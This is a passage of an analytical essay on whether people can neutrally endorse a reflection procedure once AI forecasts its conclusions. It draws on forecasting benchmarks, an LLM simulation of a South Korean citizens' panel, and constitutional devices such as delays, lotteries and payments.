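Yudkowsky did not know whether different starting designs would all converge or settle into different end points, each the best by its own standards. He was content with either, provided people ended up somewhere nice to live. That is a good reason not to fight over the design if the end points differ only in ways that people can tolerate. The Arbital article similarly says that nearly everyone might want to avoid becoming paperclips while disagreeing about pizza toppings, which the AI should leave alone. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the disagreements left after reflection would be far more serious, because a future that is nearly ideal by one group's values may lack most of what another group values. If they are right, people could have good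 reason to fight over which of two designs to use even if both would avoid the same disasters.

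## How far the conclusions of reflection can be forecast

To take sides between two reflection procedures, people need some idea of where each one leads. Clara and David had a reliable forecast only because the example gave them one. Real choosers would need a source for theirs, and the obvious candidate is an AI system. AI systems now predict world events about as accurately as the best human forecasters, at least a few months ahead. Their record at predicting the results of deliberation is shorter and much worse. When researchers simulated a real South Korean citizens' panel with six AI models, every model produced an overall majority for the side that had lost in the real panel, at least in the main version of the simulation.

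### AI forecasts of world events

People with the best records in forecasting tournaments are called superforecasters. In a 2015 study cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

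In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters. ForecastBench, which the institute runs, uses dataset questions about published figures such as share prices, and market questions from platforms where people bet on events or post probabilities for them. Several AI systems scored so close to the superforecasters that luck could explain the difference. The best, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would still produce a gap this large about 41% of the time. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, the first time an AI system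 had done so.

The institute added that superforecasters last answered its questions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer ones, and the estimate grows less reliable with time. It considers the results better evidence of parity than of superiority, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes even the claim of parity. The company has a stake, since it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objections are specific. The superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and keep revising. Some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from a database alone. AI systems may also be copying market prices. The institute had itself found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation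 of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. When the Financial Times compared an AI system with the market on American interest-rate decisions, the AI relied heavily on market prices and did no better or worse than the market. The possibility of copying matters a great deal for reflection, because there is no market price for what Clara will conclude.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI with people on new questions every season. In February Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* had reported in July that forecasters on the platform gave a bot a 15% chance of winning that cup. The winning AI's developer had worked on it for less than 150 hours. But the people who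 enter the cup are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and its questions look only about four months ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results" than stringent contests.

In a stricter comparison published on 1 December, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten Metaculus professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93% of the time. The bots trailed by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026, so Good Judgment's remark that the professionals lead "by a large margin" was already out of date. Even so, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

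Unlike these questions, a question about reflection would be conditional, such as "What will Clara conclude if she takes the quiet year?" If she takes the other year instead, nobody will ever learn the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement but still rate AI below top superforecasters on conditional questions. To measure progress, they are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because they can replay a saved game with one thing changed and see the effect. Researchers could do the same with a reflection that took place entirely inside a computer, but not with Clara's year.

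### A simulated citizens' panel

A deliberative poll is a reflection procedure for a whole public. The political scientist James Fishkin developed it to find out what people would think about an issue if they had time and good information. A random sample of citizens answers a survey, studies balanced materials, discusses the issue in small groups, questions experts and answers the survey again. The final survey gives numerical results, so anyone can check a forecast against them.

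In 2017 a South Korean public committee held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In the first survey, 57.0% of the panel members who took a side wanted to resume. The share was 59.3% after presentations and study materials and 59.2% after a three-day discussion session, and the panel recommended resuming. The share changed little even though the proportion of the panel that was undecided fell from 35.8% at the start to 3.3% at the end.

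Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried to reproduce this with AI. They selected 498 real records from the first survey to match the panel's mix of sex, age and initial opinion. For each record, they told a language model to answer as a person of that age, sex, province, occupation and party. These agents answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments and answered again. They then debated for three rounds in 83 groups of six. In a second version, each agent spoke for three rounds but saw only its own earlier remarks. The researchers ran all of this with six models. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming among those who took a side.

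| | First survey | After the summaries | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

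The agents' opening support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89%, and only Claude-Haiku-5.5 was within the margin of error of the real panel. Reading the summaries moved five of the six models towards halting, while studying the issue moved the panel slightly towards resuming. After the debate, every model had a majority for halting. Assuming no change from the panel's opening split would have given a forecast of 57%, which was off by about two points, while the closest simulation was off by ten.

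The models did better at identifying which groups leaned which way. The researchers made 21 comparisons between groups of respondents, by sex, age, region or party, that differed by more than five points in the first survey. Depending on the model, the agents put the groups in the right order in 17 to 21 of these comparisons, but their figures for each group were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

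One reason for the errors is that people with the same profile disagree, for reasons the profile leaves out. In a separate test, Jang and colleagues gave 640 invented Korean personas the original questionnaires from two national surveys. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers 46 to 47% of the time. Two real people matched in the same way did so only 4 to 8% of the time.

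Another reason is that the agents were not really deliberating with one another. In every model, agents who debated and agents who talked to themselves ended within nine points of each other. The researchers also gave each agent an argument against its position and varied the label describing its source. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents changed sides when the argument was labeled as their own previous remark, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was labeled as an expert's and 18% when it was labeled as another participant's.

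In another version, each agent was told which side its real counterpart had taken in the first survey. Five of the six models then correctly ended with a narrow majority for resuming, mostly because agents kept to the side they were given. Their accuracy therefore came from the survey rather than the simulated discussion.

These failures are weaker evidence about AI forecasting in general than they might seem. The researchers ran the models with reasoning switched off, so the agents answered without first working through the question at length. Each agent had five facts about the person it simulated, and the simulation left out the real session's expert presentations, moderators and time for questions. The AI systems that rival superforecasters do extensive research before they answer.

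A forecaster could also ask a model directly what a panel will decide, without simulating the participants. When Jang and colleagues did this, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming, but the result had been public for years, so they may only have recalled it. To check whether recall affected the simulations, the researchers gave the plant a fictional name. No model came more than two points closer to the real panel.

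### Forecasting considered opinions without simulating people

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, use the direct method for ordinary opinion polls. They ask a model to predict what percentage of people will give each answer, and compare its predictions with a large American survey and with the results of simulating respondents one at a time. A forecaster could ask a model the same kind of question about opinions after deliberation, without having it play the part of any individual.

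The direct method might also avoid some weaknesses of AI debates. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,980 runs in which five AI agents discussed one of 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents were as polite and as ready to give reasons as people are. But they began with about a third of the diversity of opinion found in human assemblies, and discussion pushed them further apart, whereas it usually brings people closer together. Flechtner also measured whether agents who agreed about the relevant considerations agreed to the same degree about what to do. Discussion improved this consistency only slightly, and mostly on practical topics rather than ethically contested ones. Clara's question about animals is ethically contested.

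A forecaster who doesn't trust a model can try a short version of the procedure on real people. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) asked 4,088 Americans for their opinions on some of 65 policy proposals that four deliberative polls had covered between 2019 and 2023. Most of them then discussed the proposals with one of six AI chatbots, for about ten minutes on average, and gave their opinions again. The proposals that gained support in the conversations tended to be those that had gained support in the polls (*p* = 0.02 for questions of national policy and 0.01 for questions about chatbots). A control group that chatted about travel showed no such pattern.

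The researchers wanted to know whether chatbots influence people in acceptable ways, so they did not present this as a forecasting method. But their result suggests that a short, cheap conversation can predict some of the change in a long deliberation. That part of the change probably comes from facts and arguments that most people find persuasive in any setting. Other effects did not carry over. Unlike the polls, the chatbots did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

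Forecasters improve by checking their predictions against results. AI companies do this by giving a bot only information from before a past event, asking it to predict the event, and adjusting it when it is wrong. Stanford's deliberative polling laboratory has conducted more than 150 polls, which would give a bot some results to train on. There is no comparable record for the long reflection or for Yudkowsky's extrapolation of everyone's wishes.

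### Public forecasts that change the result

Suppose a forecaster predicts a panel's conclusion perfectly and publishes the prediction before the panel meets. Reading it may change some members' minds. Two 1954 papers, Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that under fairly mild conditions a public prediction can still come true when people react to it.

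Say that 60% of the panel would reach a certain conclusion if nobody published anything. Some members dislike going along with a majority, so when a forecaster announces that a share *p* will reach the conclusion, the share that actually does is 0.7 − 0.4*p*. If she announces 0.6, the result is 0.46, and publishing a correct forecast has made it wrong. If she announces 0.46 instead, the result is about 0.52. Her announcement comes true only if

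*p* = 0.7 − 0.4*p*

which gives 1.4*p* = 0.7, or *p* = 0.5. If she announces that half the panel will reach the conclusion, half of it will.

Such a number exists for many other patterns of reaction. On a graph with the announced share along the bottom and the resulting share up the side, a diagonal line marks the points where the two are equal. The curve of results starts on or above this line, because no share can be below 0, and ends on or below it, because no share can exceed 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the line somewhere. A theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer extends the argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

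The forecaster has to know how people will react to the forecast as well as what they think, and mistakes about their reactions can grow. In the example, if she announces 0.55 instead of 0.5, the result is 0.48, so an announcement that is off by five points misses the result by seven. Even a correct announcement can change the outcome greatly. The panel would have had a 60% majority without a forecast, but the only forecast that comes true when announced produces a tie.

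When people prefer to join a majority, more than one forecast may come true if announced. Suppose 20% of the panel will reach the conclusion if the announced share is 35% or less, 80% will if it is 65% or more, and the share rises steadily in between. A forecast of 20%, 50% or 80% would then be correct. A forecaster who likes the conclusion can announce 80% and so choose the outcome, as the dishonest standard-setter does, without anyone finding a mistake in her record.

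### A deliberator who does the opposite

Now suppose that Clara must give her whole sum either to animals or to people, and that she is determined to do the opposite of whatever anyone publicly predicts. If the forecaster says "animals", she gives to people, and vice versa, so neither announcement can come true. The 1954 results do not apply, because they require a quantity that can take intermediate values, and Clara has only two options.

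A private forecast can still be right. A forecaster who knows Clara well can write down what she will do if she hears no prediction and keep the note sealed until the last day. The forecaster could also predict that Clara will give to people after hearing the public prediction "animals", as long as she doesn't find out about this second prediction. Her contrariness prevents anyone from correctly telling her in advance what she will decide, but it doesn't make her decision harder to predict.

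A group of contrary people can be easier to forecast publicly than a single contrary person. If everyone on a panel rejects a conclusion once the announced share of members predicted to accept it passes one half, actual acceptance drops from everyone to no one at that point and may never match the announcement. But if some members reject it when the announced share reaches 10%, others at 20%, and so on evenly up to 100%, actual acceptance falls gradually as the announced share rises, and an announcement of 50% will be about right.

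Few people are as stubborn as this Clara, but anyone who reflects on their own values has a milder form of the same problem. Ann and Ben could read the consultant's estimate without the customers on the panel learning of it. Clara both chooses the design and does the reflecting, so if she uses a forecast to choose, she will know it while she reflects. If she learns that the quiet year would lead her to give 25% to animals, she may spend that year looking for reasons why 25% is too low, or she may stop thinking once she has reached it. A forecast for Clara has to allow for its own effect on her. David can use an ordinary forecast, provided he keeps it from her. In a reflection procedure for all of humanity, everyone with a say in the design would also take part, so they would all be in Clara's position.

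### Chance, cost and better reasoners

Gloor worried that reflection may depend on accidents, such as which argument a person meets first. This does not always prevent forecasting, because if Clara's reading list and its order are fixed, a good enough forecaster can take the order into account. Forecasting is harder when the accidents cannot be foreseen at the start of reflection, such as a friend's illness or a chance remark. Suppose that, because of such accidents, Clara would side with animals in 60 out of 100 repetitions of the same plan. Nobody could justify a forecast more confident than 60%. Ben refused the customers' panel only when his chance of losing passed 62.5%, so if he and Ann had faced a procedure as unpredictable as Clara's, no justified forecast could have broken their agreement.

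Real deliberative polls show some of this dependence on accidents. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied a poll in which 617 people at American colleges discussed policy in 116 small groups. Groups whose members voiced more support for a proposal shifted further towards it, especially when the speakers gave good justifications. Members who had not spoken about the proposal also moved with their group, though a little less. Organisers of these polls assign people to groups at random, so the assignment may influence a person's final opinion. The researchers caution that their data don't prove the discussion caused the shifts.

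They also looked at two larger polls, one of which covered 32 countries, and compared participants with people who only answered the surveys. On more than nine questions in ten, the order of opinion, meaning who was more in favour than whom, changed more among those who took part in the discussion. A poll's average can therefore stay the same while many participants change their position in that order.

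The average of a large poll is easier to forecast than one respondent's opinion. Suppose chance differences between rooms typically shift a group's average by ten points in either direction. Over 100 rooms, these shifts mostly cancel, and the overall average moves by only about one point. Clara reflects only once, so chance shifts in her conclusion don't cancel. The same is true of a citizens' assembly that meets as a single body, as British Columbia's did.

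Some experts doubt that better AI will reduce this kind of uncertainty much. Astral Codex Ten quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think chance limits how accurate these forecasts can be, and that people are already close to that limit. If AI only matches the best forecasters over the next few years, that will support their view. Even then, people might be much further from the limit on questions about deliberation, which hardly anyone has practised forecasting.

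The computation a forecast requires is a separate obstacle. The surest way to forecast a procedure's outcome is to run the procedure, and sometimes there is no quicker way. Anyone with a table of votes can apply an electoral formula in seconds, but nobody knows a shortcut for predicting the output of a cryptographic hash function. Reflection could be easy to forecast if a few deep convictions settle the conclusion. But if every conversation matters, predicting the conclusion of a reflection that lasts for centuries would mean simulating most of those conversations. By the end, the forecaster would more or less have carried out the reflection, and choosers who waited for the forecast would no longer be endorsing the procedure in advance.

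Sampling can make it easier to forecast how a large population will divide. The 471-member Shin-Kori panel can serve as a forecast of what South Koreans in general would have concluded after the same three days. If the panel was a fair sample, its figure of 59.2% has a margin of error of about four and a half points, which is small enough to show which side would have won. A sample is less useful when people influence one another over years across a whole society, because a few hundred people can't reproduce that.

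Forecasters also have trouble predicting anyone who reasons better than they do. If a chess player could work out every move a champion would make, she would play as well as the champion. Similarly, a forecaster who could follow a wiser person's reasoning to its end would already have the argument that convinces that person. An AI that predicts what Clara will conclude on her own may not face this problem, because it may reason better than she does. But Clara plans to use AI help, Gloor imagines a superintelligent adviser, and Yudkowsky would extrapolate people who know more and think faster. A forecaster today would have to predict what people will conclude with the help of systems that don't exist yet.

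Forecasts of AI progress have a poor record. According to Astral Codex Ten, both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated it every year. For example, in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of open questions in mathematics, within the year. If forecasters are this wrong about what future AI can do, they are likely to be wrong about what people who rely on it will conclude.

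### Forecasting which side a procedure favours

Someone choosing a procedure for reflection doesn't need to predict most of the details that make reflection hard to predict. A spectator who couldn't guess any of a champion's moves can still predict that the champion will beat a beginner. Similarly, David wants to know whether the quiet year or the year that starts in a slaughterhouse will lead to less being given to animals, and for that he doesn't need to know which arguments will persuade Clara or what she will write on the last day.

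A rough forecast can show which of the two years has the higher share. Suppose the true shares are 25% for the quiet year and 55% for the other, and a forecaster estimates each one separately, with errors that follow a bell curve and are typically about ten points. Her estimates will put the two years in the right order about 98% of the time. If the true shares are 38% and 43%, she will get the order right only about 64% of the time, but David has much less at stake. Errors that affect both estimates equally, such as misjudging how soft-hearted Clara is, don't affect the comparison. Rough forecasts therefore work best when the designs lead to very different conclusions, which is when people have most reason to fight over them.

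A forecast of the winning side can also remain true after publication more easily than a forecast of the exact share. Suppose that when a forecaster announces that a share *p* of a panel will reach a conclusion, the share that does so is 0.95 − 0.4*p*. The only exact forecast that comes true is about 0.68. But the share will be at least 0.55 whatever she announces, so she can correctly announce that a majority will reach the conclusion. She only needs to know that people's reaction to the forecast is too weak to change the winner.

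In the main Shin-Kori simulation, all six models failed even this easier test, while the panel's own first survey passed it. A first survey won't always do so well, because deliberative polls sometimes produce large shifts in opinion. Still, asking participants what they think now takes little effort, and it may be enough to show some of them whom a procedure would favour. In the choice between counting everyone equally and giving the wealthy more weight, for example, a rich person may want a different future from most other people. If she expects that difference to survive reflection, she already knows which way of counting she prefers, without having to predict how the arguments will go.

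## Ways to keep or restore uncertainty

A forecast that shows which side a procedure favours gives the other side a reason to reject it. People who want to keep agreeing on procedures can make the result harder to foresee, commit themselves before anyone foresees it, or add chance by drawing lots. They can also accept the forecast and bargain over the result. A forecaster who is almost never wrong would defeat some of these methods and help with others.

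### Wider scope and longer life

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, studied rules that leave officials uncertain who will gain from their decisions. With a blind trust, for example, an official who regulates the stock market hands her investments to a manager who does not tell her what he holds, so she cannot tilt a decision towards her own shares. Buchanan and Tullock wrote about uncertainty among the people who choose a constitution, while Vermeule looks for clauses that impose the same uncertainty on the people who later govern under it.

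Some constitutional clauses preserve uncertainty by widening the scope of a decision. The American constitution forbids bills of attainder, which punish particular people without a trial. Legislators who have to write a penalty for everybody run at least a small risk that it will fall on them or their allies. Vermeule uses invented statutes to show that wide scope is not always enough. A law putting to death anyone named Vermeule who steals in future obviously targets one man. A law putting to death everybody who has already stolen covers the whole population, but legislators can pass it without fear if they know that neither they nor their friends have ever stolen. They run a risk only if the law applies to everybody's future thefts.

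Perfect forecasts would remove that risk too. Legislators who could foresee every theft of the next ten years would know whom a law on future thefts would punish, just as they already know who has stolen in the past.

Other rules create uncertainty by lasting a long time. At the 1787 convention that drafted the American constitution, George Mason argued that wealthy delegates should protect the poor, because within a few years their own descendants would be scattered among the poor. Vermeule thinks such appeals had a limited effect. Delegates from large and small states often pursued their states' immediate interests and had to settle major questions partly by bargaining.

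One reason is that people care less about the distant future. Suppose a rule would give a party 10 in its first term and cost it 4 in each of the next four, a total loss of 6. If the party counts each term half as much as the one before, the later losses weigh only 3.75, and the rule looks like a gain of 6.25. Even if the losses continued forever, they would never weigh more than 4.

Decision-makers can also keep a rule from binding them in future cases by making it narrow. When the US Supreme Court settled the 2000 presidential election in *Bush v. Gore*, it limited its reasoning to "the present circumstances". Judges might normally worry that a precedent will later help the other side, but that worry doesn't arise if the ruling applies only once.

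A procedure that will last a long time can keep its choosers uncertain even as forecasts improve, but how well it does so depends on how far ahead they look. A legislator who cares about the next thirty years won't know which procedure will benefit her until somebody can forecast that far, but one who cares only about the next election may already have the forecast she needs from her party's pollsters.

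### Rules that take effect later

A delay deals with impatience by removing short-term gains from the decision. If a law cannot take effect for several years, nobody can pass it for next year's gains.

Under a clause added to Greece's constitution in 2001, a new electoral system applies from the election after next, unless two-thirds of all members of parliament vote to use it sooner. *Political System Changes in Greece after the 2015 General Election* (Aravantinou Leonidi, Kalyviotou and Lorencka, 2017) explains that governing parties had been changing the system a few months before elections to win them.

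The clause has since delayed changes by both main parties. In 2016 the left-wing Syriza government abolished the 50 extra seats that went to the party with the most votes. Its proposal to apply the change immediately won 179 votes, 21 short of the 200 it needed. The 2019 election therefore took place under the old rules, and Syriza lost to the conservative New Democracy party. New Democracy brought back a bonus in January 2020, but only 163 members voted for it, according to Naftemporiki's *New election law favoring bonus majority system passed in Greece* (2020). The next election would therefore use the system that Syriza had chosen.

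That election was due in May 2023. A month earlier, Difford (2023), in *Greece changes electoral law, then changes it back*, expected the bonus to return in 2027, but it returned five weeks after the May vote. New Democracy won 40.79% of the votes and 146 seats in May, five short of a majority. According to *Greece Holds Early Parliamentary Elections Again* (2023), a bulletin from the Polish research institute PISM, Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis refused to form a government and wanted another election because the new law would then apply. In June his party won 40.55% and 158 seats (Bali 2023, *Greece*). The bonus added more than these 12 seats, because more small parties passed the 3% threshold in June. Under the May rules, New Democracy's June votes would have given it only about 130 seats.

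The drafters had measured the delay in elections, so a prime minister who can bring about an election can shorten it. Vermeule mentions choosing a law's starting date at random, and Mitsotakis could not have influenced such a date. But any delay works only if it lasts longer than forecasts can reach, and long delays make laws out of date. If every law had to wait ten years, people would always live under laws written by legislators who knew nothing about the decade since.

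The American constitution delays pay rises for members of Congress until after the next election of representatives. A member who might lose her seat can't tell whether she or her rival will receive the rise. A reliable forecast that she will keep the seat would again tempt her to vote for a rise for her own benefit. Vermeule notes that a different rule could refuse the rise to any member who voted for it. Similarly, the French assembly that drafted the constitution of 1791 barred its own members from the first legislature elected under it.

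Better forecasts do not weaken such bans, because the people deciding already know they will not gain. But a ban works only when somebody has no stake in the decision or can give their stake up, and everyone has a stake in a reflection procedure for all of humanity.

### Agreeing before anyone can forecast

In 1886 the US Senate debated a bill on how Congress should count the votes for president. Vermeule quotes Senator Sherman, who pointed out that the bill had come up at the start of an administration, "when no party advantage can be derived from our decision". During a disputed election, senators would have known which way of counting would make their own candidate president.

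The economists Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, distinguish three stages at which people can judge a rule: before anyone has private information, when each person has learned only her own, and when everybody knows everything. At each stage, one can either consider or ignore whether the rule gives people a reason to lie about what they know, which yields six standards of efficiency. A rule meets a standard if no available alternative would make somebody better off, as people judge it at that stage, without making somebody else worse off.

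The shop example shows why the timing of the agreement matters. Before there is any forecast, Ann and Ben each expect 6 from the customers' panel and 5 from taking turns. Suppose Ann privately learns that the panel will pick Ben, which makes the panel worth only 2 to her. If she has not signed, she refuses. If both have signed and neither can withdraw alone, she can only propose that they go back to taking turns. Ben will infer from her proposal that he is about to become manager, and turn her down. If Ann instead learns that she will win, she keeps quiet. The agreement holds in both cases because a refusal after signing leaves them with the panel, whereas a refusal before signing left them taking turns.

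Holmstrom and Myerson ask whether an agreed rule would survive if people could replace it by a unanimous vote after learning their private information. They call a rule that would survive "durable". Efficient rules aren't always durable. In one of their examples, everybody might reject a rule that is efficient even after allowing for people's incentives to lie. A rule has to serve people in every situation they might turn out to be in, and once they know which one they are in, they may all prefer something else.

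The test also assumes that nobody can change the rule without everyone's consent. A minority has much less protection in a legislature whose majority can rewrite the rules, as Speaker Reed's opponents found in 1890.

A perfect forecast that arrives after signing does no harm to a durable and binding agreement. If it is available before signing, the parties are tempted to look at it. Suppose Ann and Ben can each look secretly, and neither suspects the other of looking. The table gives their average payoffs.

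| | Ben doesn't look | Ben looks |
|---|---|---|
| Ann doesn't look | Ann 6, Ben 6 | Ann 3.5, Ben 7.5 |
| Ann looks | Ann 7.5, Ben 3.5 | Ann 5, Ben 5 |

Ann and Ben each gain 1.5 by looking, whatever the other does. If both look, whoever would lose before the panel always refuses it, so they keep taking turns and get 5 each instead of 6. A promise not to look would help only if each could check that the other had kept it.

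Parties to an agreement can avoid the problem by signing before the forecast exists. People who want a reflection procedure for humanity could similarly commit to one while AI is still bad at predicting deliberation, as it was in the simulations of the South Korean panel. But they would be choosing a design when they knew least about which designs have faults. The commitment would also have to bind people who later foresaw the conclusion and had the power to stop the procedure.

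### Drawing lots between procedures

Suppose Ann and Ben missed their chance to agree early, and both now know that the panel, P, will choose Ann. Ben proposes a panel of suppliers instead, which is certain to choose him and is worth 10 to him and 2 to Ann, the reverse of P's values. Each refuses the other's panel, but they might agree to draw lots between the two. If P is drawn with probability *w*, the draw is worth 2 + 8*w* to Ann and 10 − 8*w* to Ben. Both prefer it to taking turns when *w* is between 0.375 and 0.625. At even odds each expects 6, as they did before the forecast.

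A model of the customers' preferences cannot predict which of two balls will come out of a well-mixed bag. Even a very good forecaster cannot predict this kind of physical randomness, provided that nobody can see or control the draw in the way that Ana could read the settings of the coin machine. The loser can also be told that the result could easily have gone the other way, which is the reason Spiekermann thinks he is owed. If the customers had always preferred Ann, their panel's result could not easily have gone the other way, even when Ben did not know their preference.

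In *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), the political theorist Peter Stone describes the main property of lotteries as a "sanitizing effect", because they keep all reasons, good and bad, out of a decision. *Lottery* (2013), a post on a blog about selection by lot, pairs this with Olly Dowlen's emphasis on "arationality", the fact that a draw involves no reasoning. In a discussion on the same blog, *Sanitization, Arrationality or should it be called Super-Humanity?* (2012), Stone contrasts a lottery with a judgement call, which a person makes for reasons she cannot fully put into words. A coin toss excludes unspoken reasons as well as spoken ones, so it also shuts out biases that the people involved don't know they have.

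American courts randomly select jury pools and panels of judges, which makes it harder for litigants to arrange a friendly hearing. Vermeule finds almost no lotteries in American constitutional law. He cites the social theorist Jon Elster's suggestion that people would rather go through the rituals of reasoning than admit that reason cannot settle a question.

Ann and Ben know whom each panel would choose, so drawing lots between the panels is the same as drawing lots for the job. This shuts out good reasons for choosing one candidate over the other. If the customers are good at spotting the better manager, the partners lose the benefit of their judgment.

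Ann and Ben can also disagree about the odds. Ann would like *w* to be 0.625, which gives her 7 and Ben 5, and Ben would like 0.375. Even odds are an obvious compromise when two panels mirror each other, but with a longer list, people can disagree about which panels belong on it. If every proposed panel has an equal chance, and three favour Ann and two favour Ben, *w* is 0.6 and Ben still accepts. If Ann adds a fourth that favours her, *w* rises to about 0.67 and he refuses.

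Ben can object to the fourth panel only if he knows that it favours Ann. If only Ann can forecast the panels' choices, she can fill the whole list with panels that would choose her, and even a random draw will make her manager every time. Accurate forecasts therefore help Ben if he has them too.

A draw also fails if one person finds every procedure on the list worse than the default. Clara's two plans for her year of reflection would send 25% and 55% of her money to animals. Her brother David can insist on the default of 10%, so he would reject a draw between the plans at any odds. They would have to add a procedure that he expects to prefer to the default.

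### Paying the loser

If Ann and Ben both know that the panel will choose her, she can pay him to accept the panel. Compared with taking turns, the panel gives her 5 more and him 3 less, so any payment from 3 to 5 leaves neither of them worse off. A payment of 4 gives each of them 6.

Economists connect such bargains with the Coase theorem, the claim that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient arrangement whatever rights they start with. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford 1985) examines the extent to which private information and the timing of people's commitments limit what contracts can achieve.

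Accurate forecasts make this bargain easier, as long as both sides believe them. If both think Ann has a chance *q* of winning, the acceptable payments run from 8*q* − 5 to 8*q* − 3. But suppose Ann thinks she has an even chance before the panel, while Ben is sure that she will win. She will pay at most 1 and he will ask for at least 3, so there is no deal. A forecast they both trusted would let them reach one.

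The price depends heavily on the default. Suppose the partners' existing arrangement gave Ann 7 and Ben 3 instead of 5 each. Ben would then accept a payment of 1, and Ann would pay up to 3. If they split the gain equally, she would end up with 8 and he with 4. The panel and the forecast are the same as before, but Ben gets less because he has less to fall back on. Each partner therefore has a reason to improve their own fallback before bargaining starts, to worsen the other's, or to exaggerate how good the existing arrangement is.

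Ann and Ben also no longer need the panel. They could appoint Ann, have her pay Ben, and spare the customers the interviews. They would be agreeing on an outcome, and the panel would add nothing except perhaps some dignity to the announcement.

Payments can also protect a procedure whose result nobody knows yet. Suppose the partners agree at the start that whoever becomes manager will pay the other 4. Each then ends up with 6, so neither has any reason to look at a forecast or to withdraw after seeing one. Any payment from 3 to 5 would keep both from withdrawing, but only 4 makes them indifferent to who wins.

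This depends on the winner having something to hand over that the loser values. A party cannot easily compensate a rival for losing its seats, and Clara would not regard a cheque from David as compensation for what she thinks is a wrong done to animals. When people disagree about values, they may have to compensate each other with outcomes rather than money. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine groups doing this by dividing the galaxies, so that each gets part of the universe to use as it thinks best.

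### Publishing the forecast to everyone

If the consultant has to tell both partners what she knows, Ann can no longer exploit Ben's ignorance. But whoever is going to lose still refuses the panel, so the partners would need a draw or a payment to get back to the 6 each could expect when neither knew anything.

A duty to publish also removes Ann's reason to order a forecast, because one that she must share before signing will leave her with 5 instead of 6. An enforceable duty could therefore keep both partners uncertain, since neither would profit from knowing.

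Such a duty is hard to enforce when a person can make a forecast alone on a computer. Ann might also publish a vague forecast and keep a more precise one to herself. Suppose the published forecast gives her a 60% chance of winning, and Ben agrees to the panel on that basis. If Ann already knows the result, she agrees only in the 60 cases out of 100 that she will win. Ben gets 2 in those cases and 5 in the other 40, an average of 3.2, when he could have had 5 by always refusing.

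People with the same forecast may still differ in what they can do about it. Before Greece's election in June 2023, the Robert Schuman Foundation (2023) published a forecast that New Democracy would win about 41% of the votes and, with the bonus seats, an absolute majority. The other parties could read this as easily as New Democracy could, but the president had already dissolved parliament, and changing the electoral system with immediate effect would have taken 200 votes. Publishing a forecast can also change how participants behave, so the forecaster has to allow for their reactions.

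If Ben knows only what one panel will decide, he cannot tell whether Ann picked it over hundreds of others that would have chosen him. He would need forecasts for all the possible panels, or access to the forecaster so that he could ask about panels Ann had not mentioned.

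## Whether neutral endorsement survives accurate forecasts

Two people who both know what a procedure will decide may still accept it if they draw lots, or if the winner pays the loser. They then have an agreement, but someone who accepts for the sake of a payment is not neutral about the result. People who propose reflection procedures usually want more than this. They hope that people with opposing values can endorse the same way of thinking without asking whom it favours. Five premises seem to show that nobody could do so once AI can predict the conclusions:

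1. Reflection procedures that reasonable people could defend lead to different conclusions.
2. A forecaster can predict those conclusions accurately.
3. The people who choose a procedure know the forecasts.
4. They disagree about which conclusion would be best.
5. Anyone who knows where each procedure leads, and chooses one of them, is choosing its conclusion over the others.

Therefore, nobody can choose a reflection procedure neutrally.

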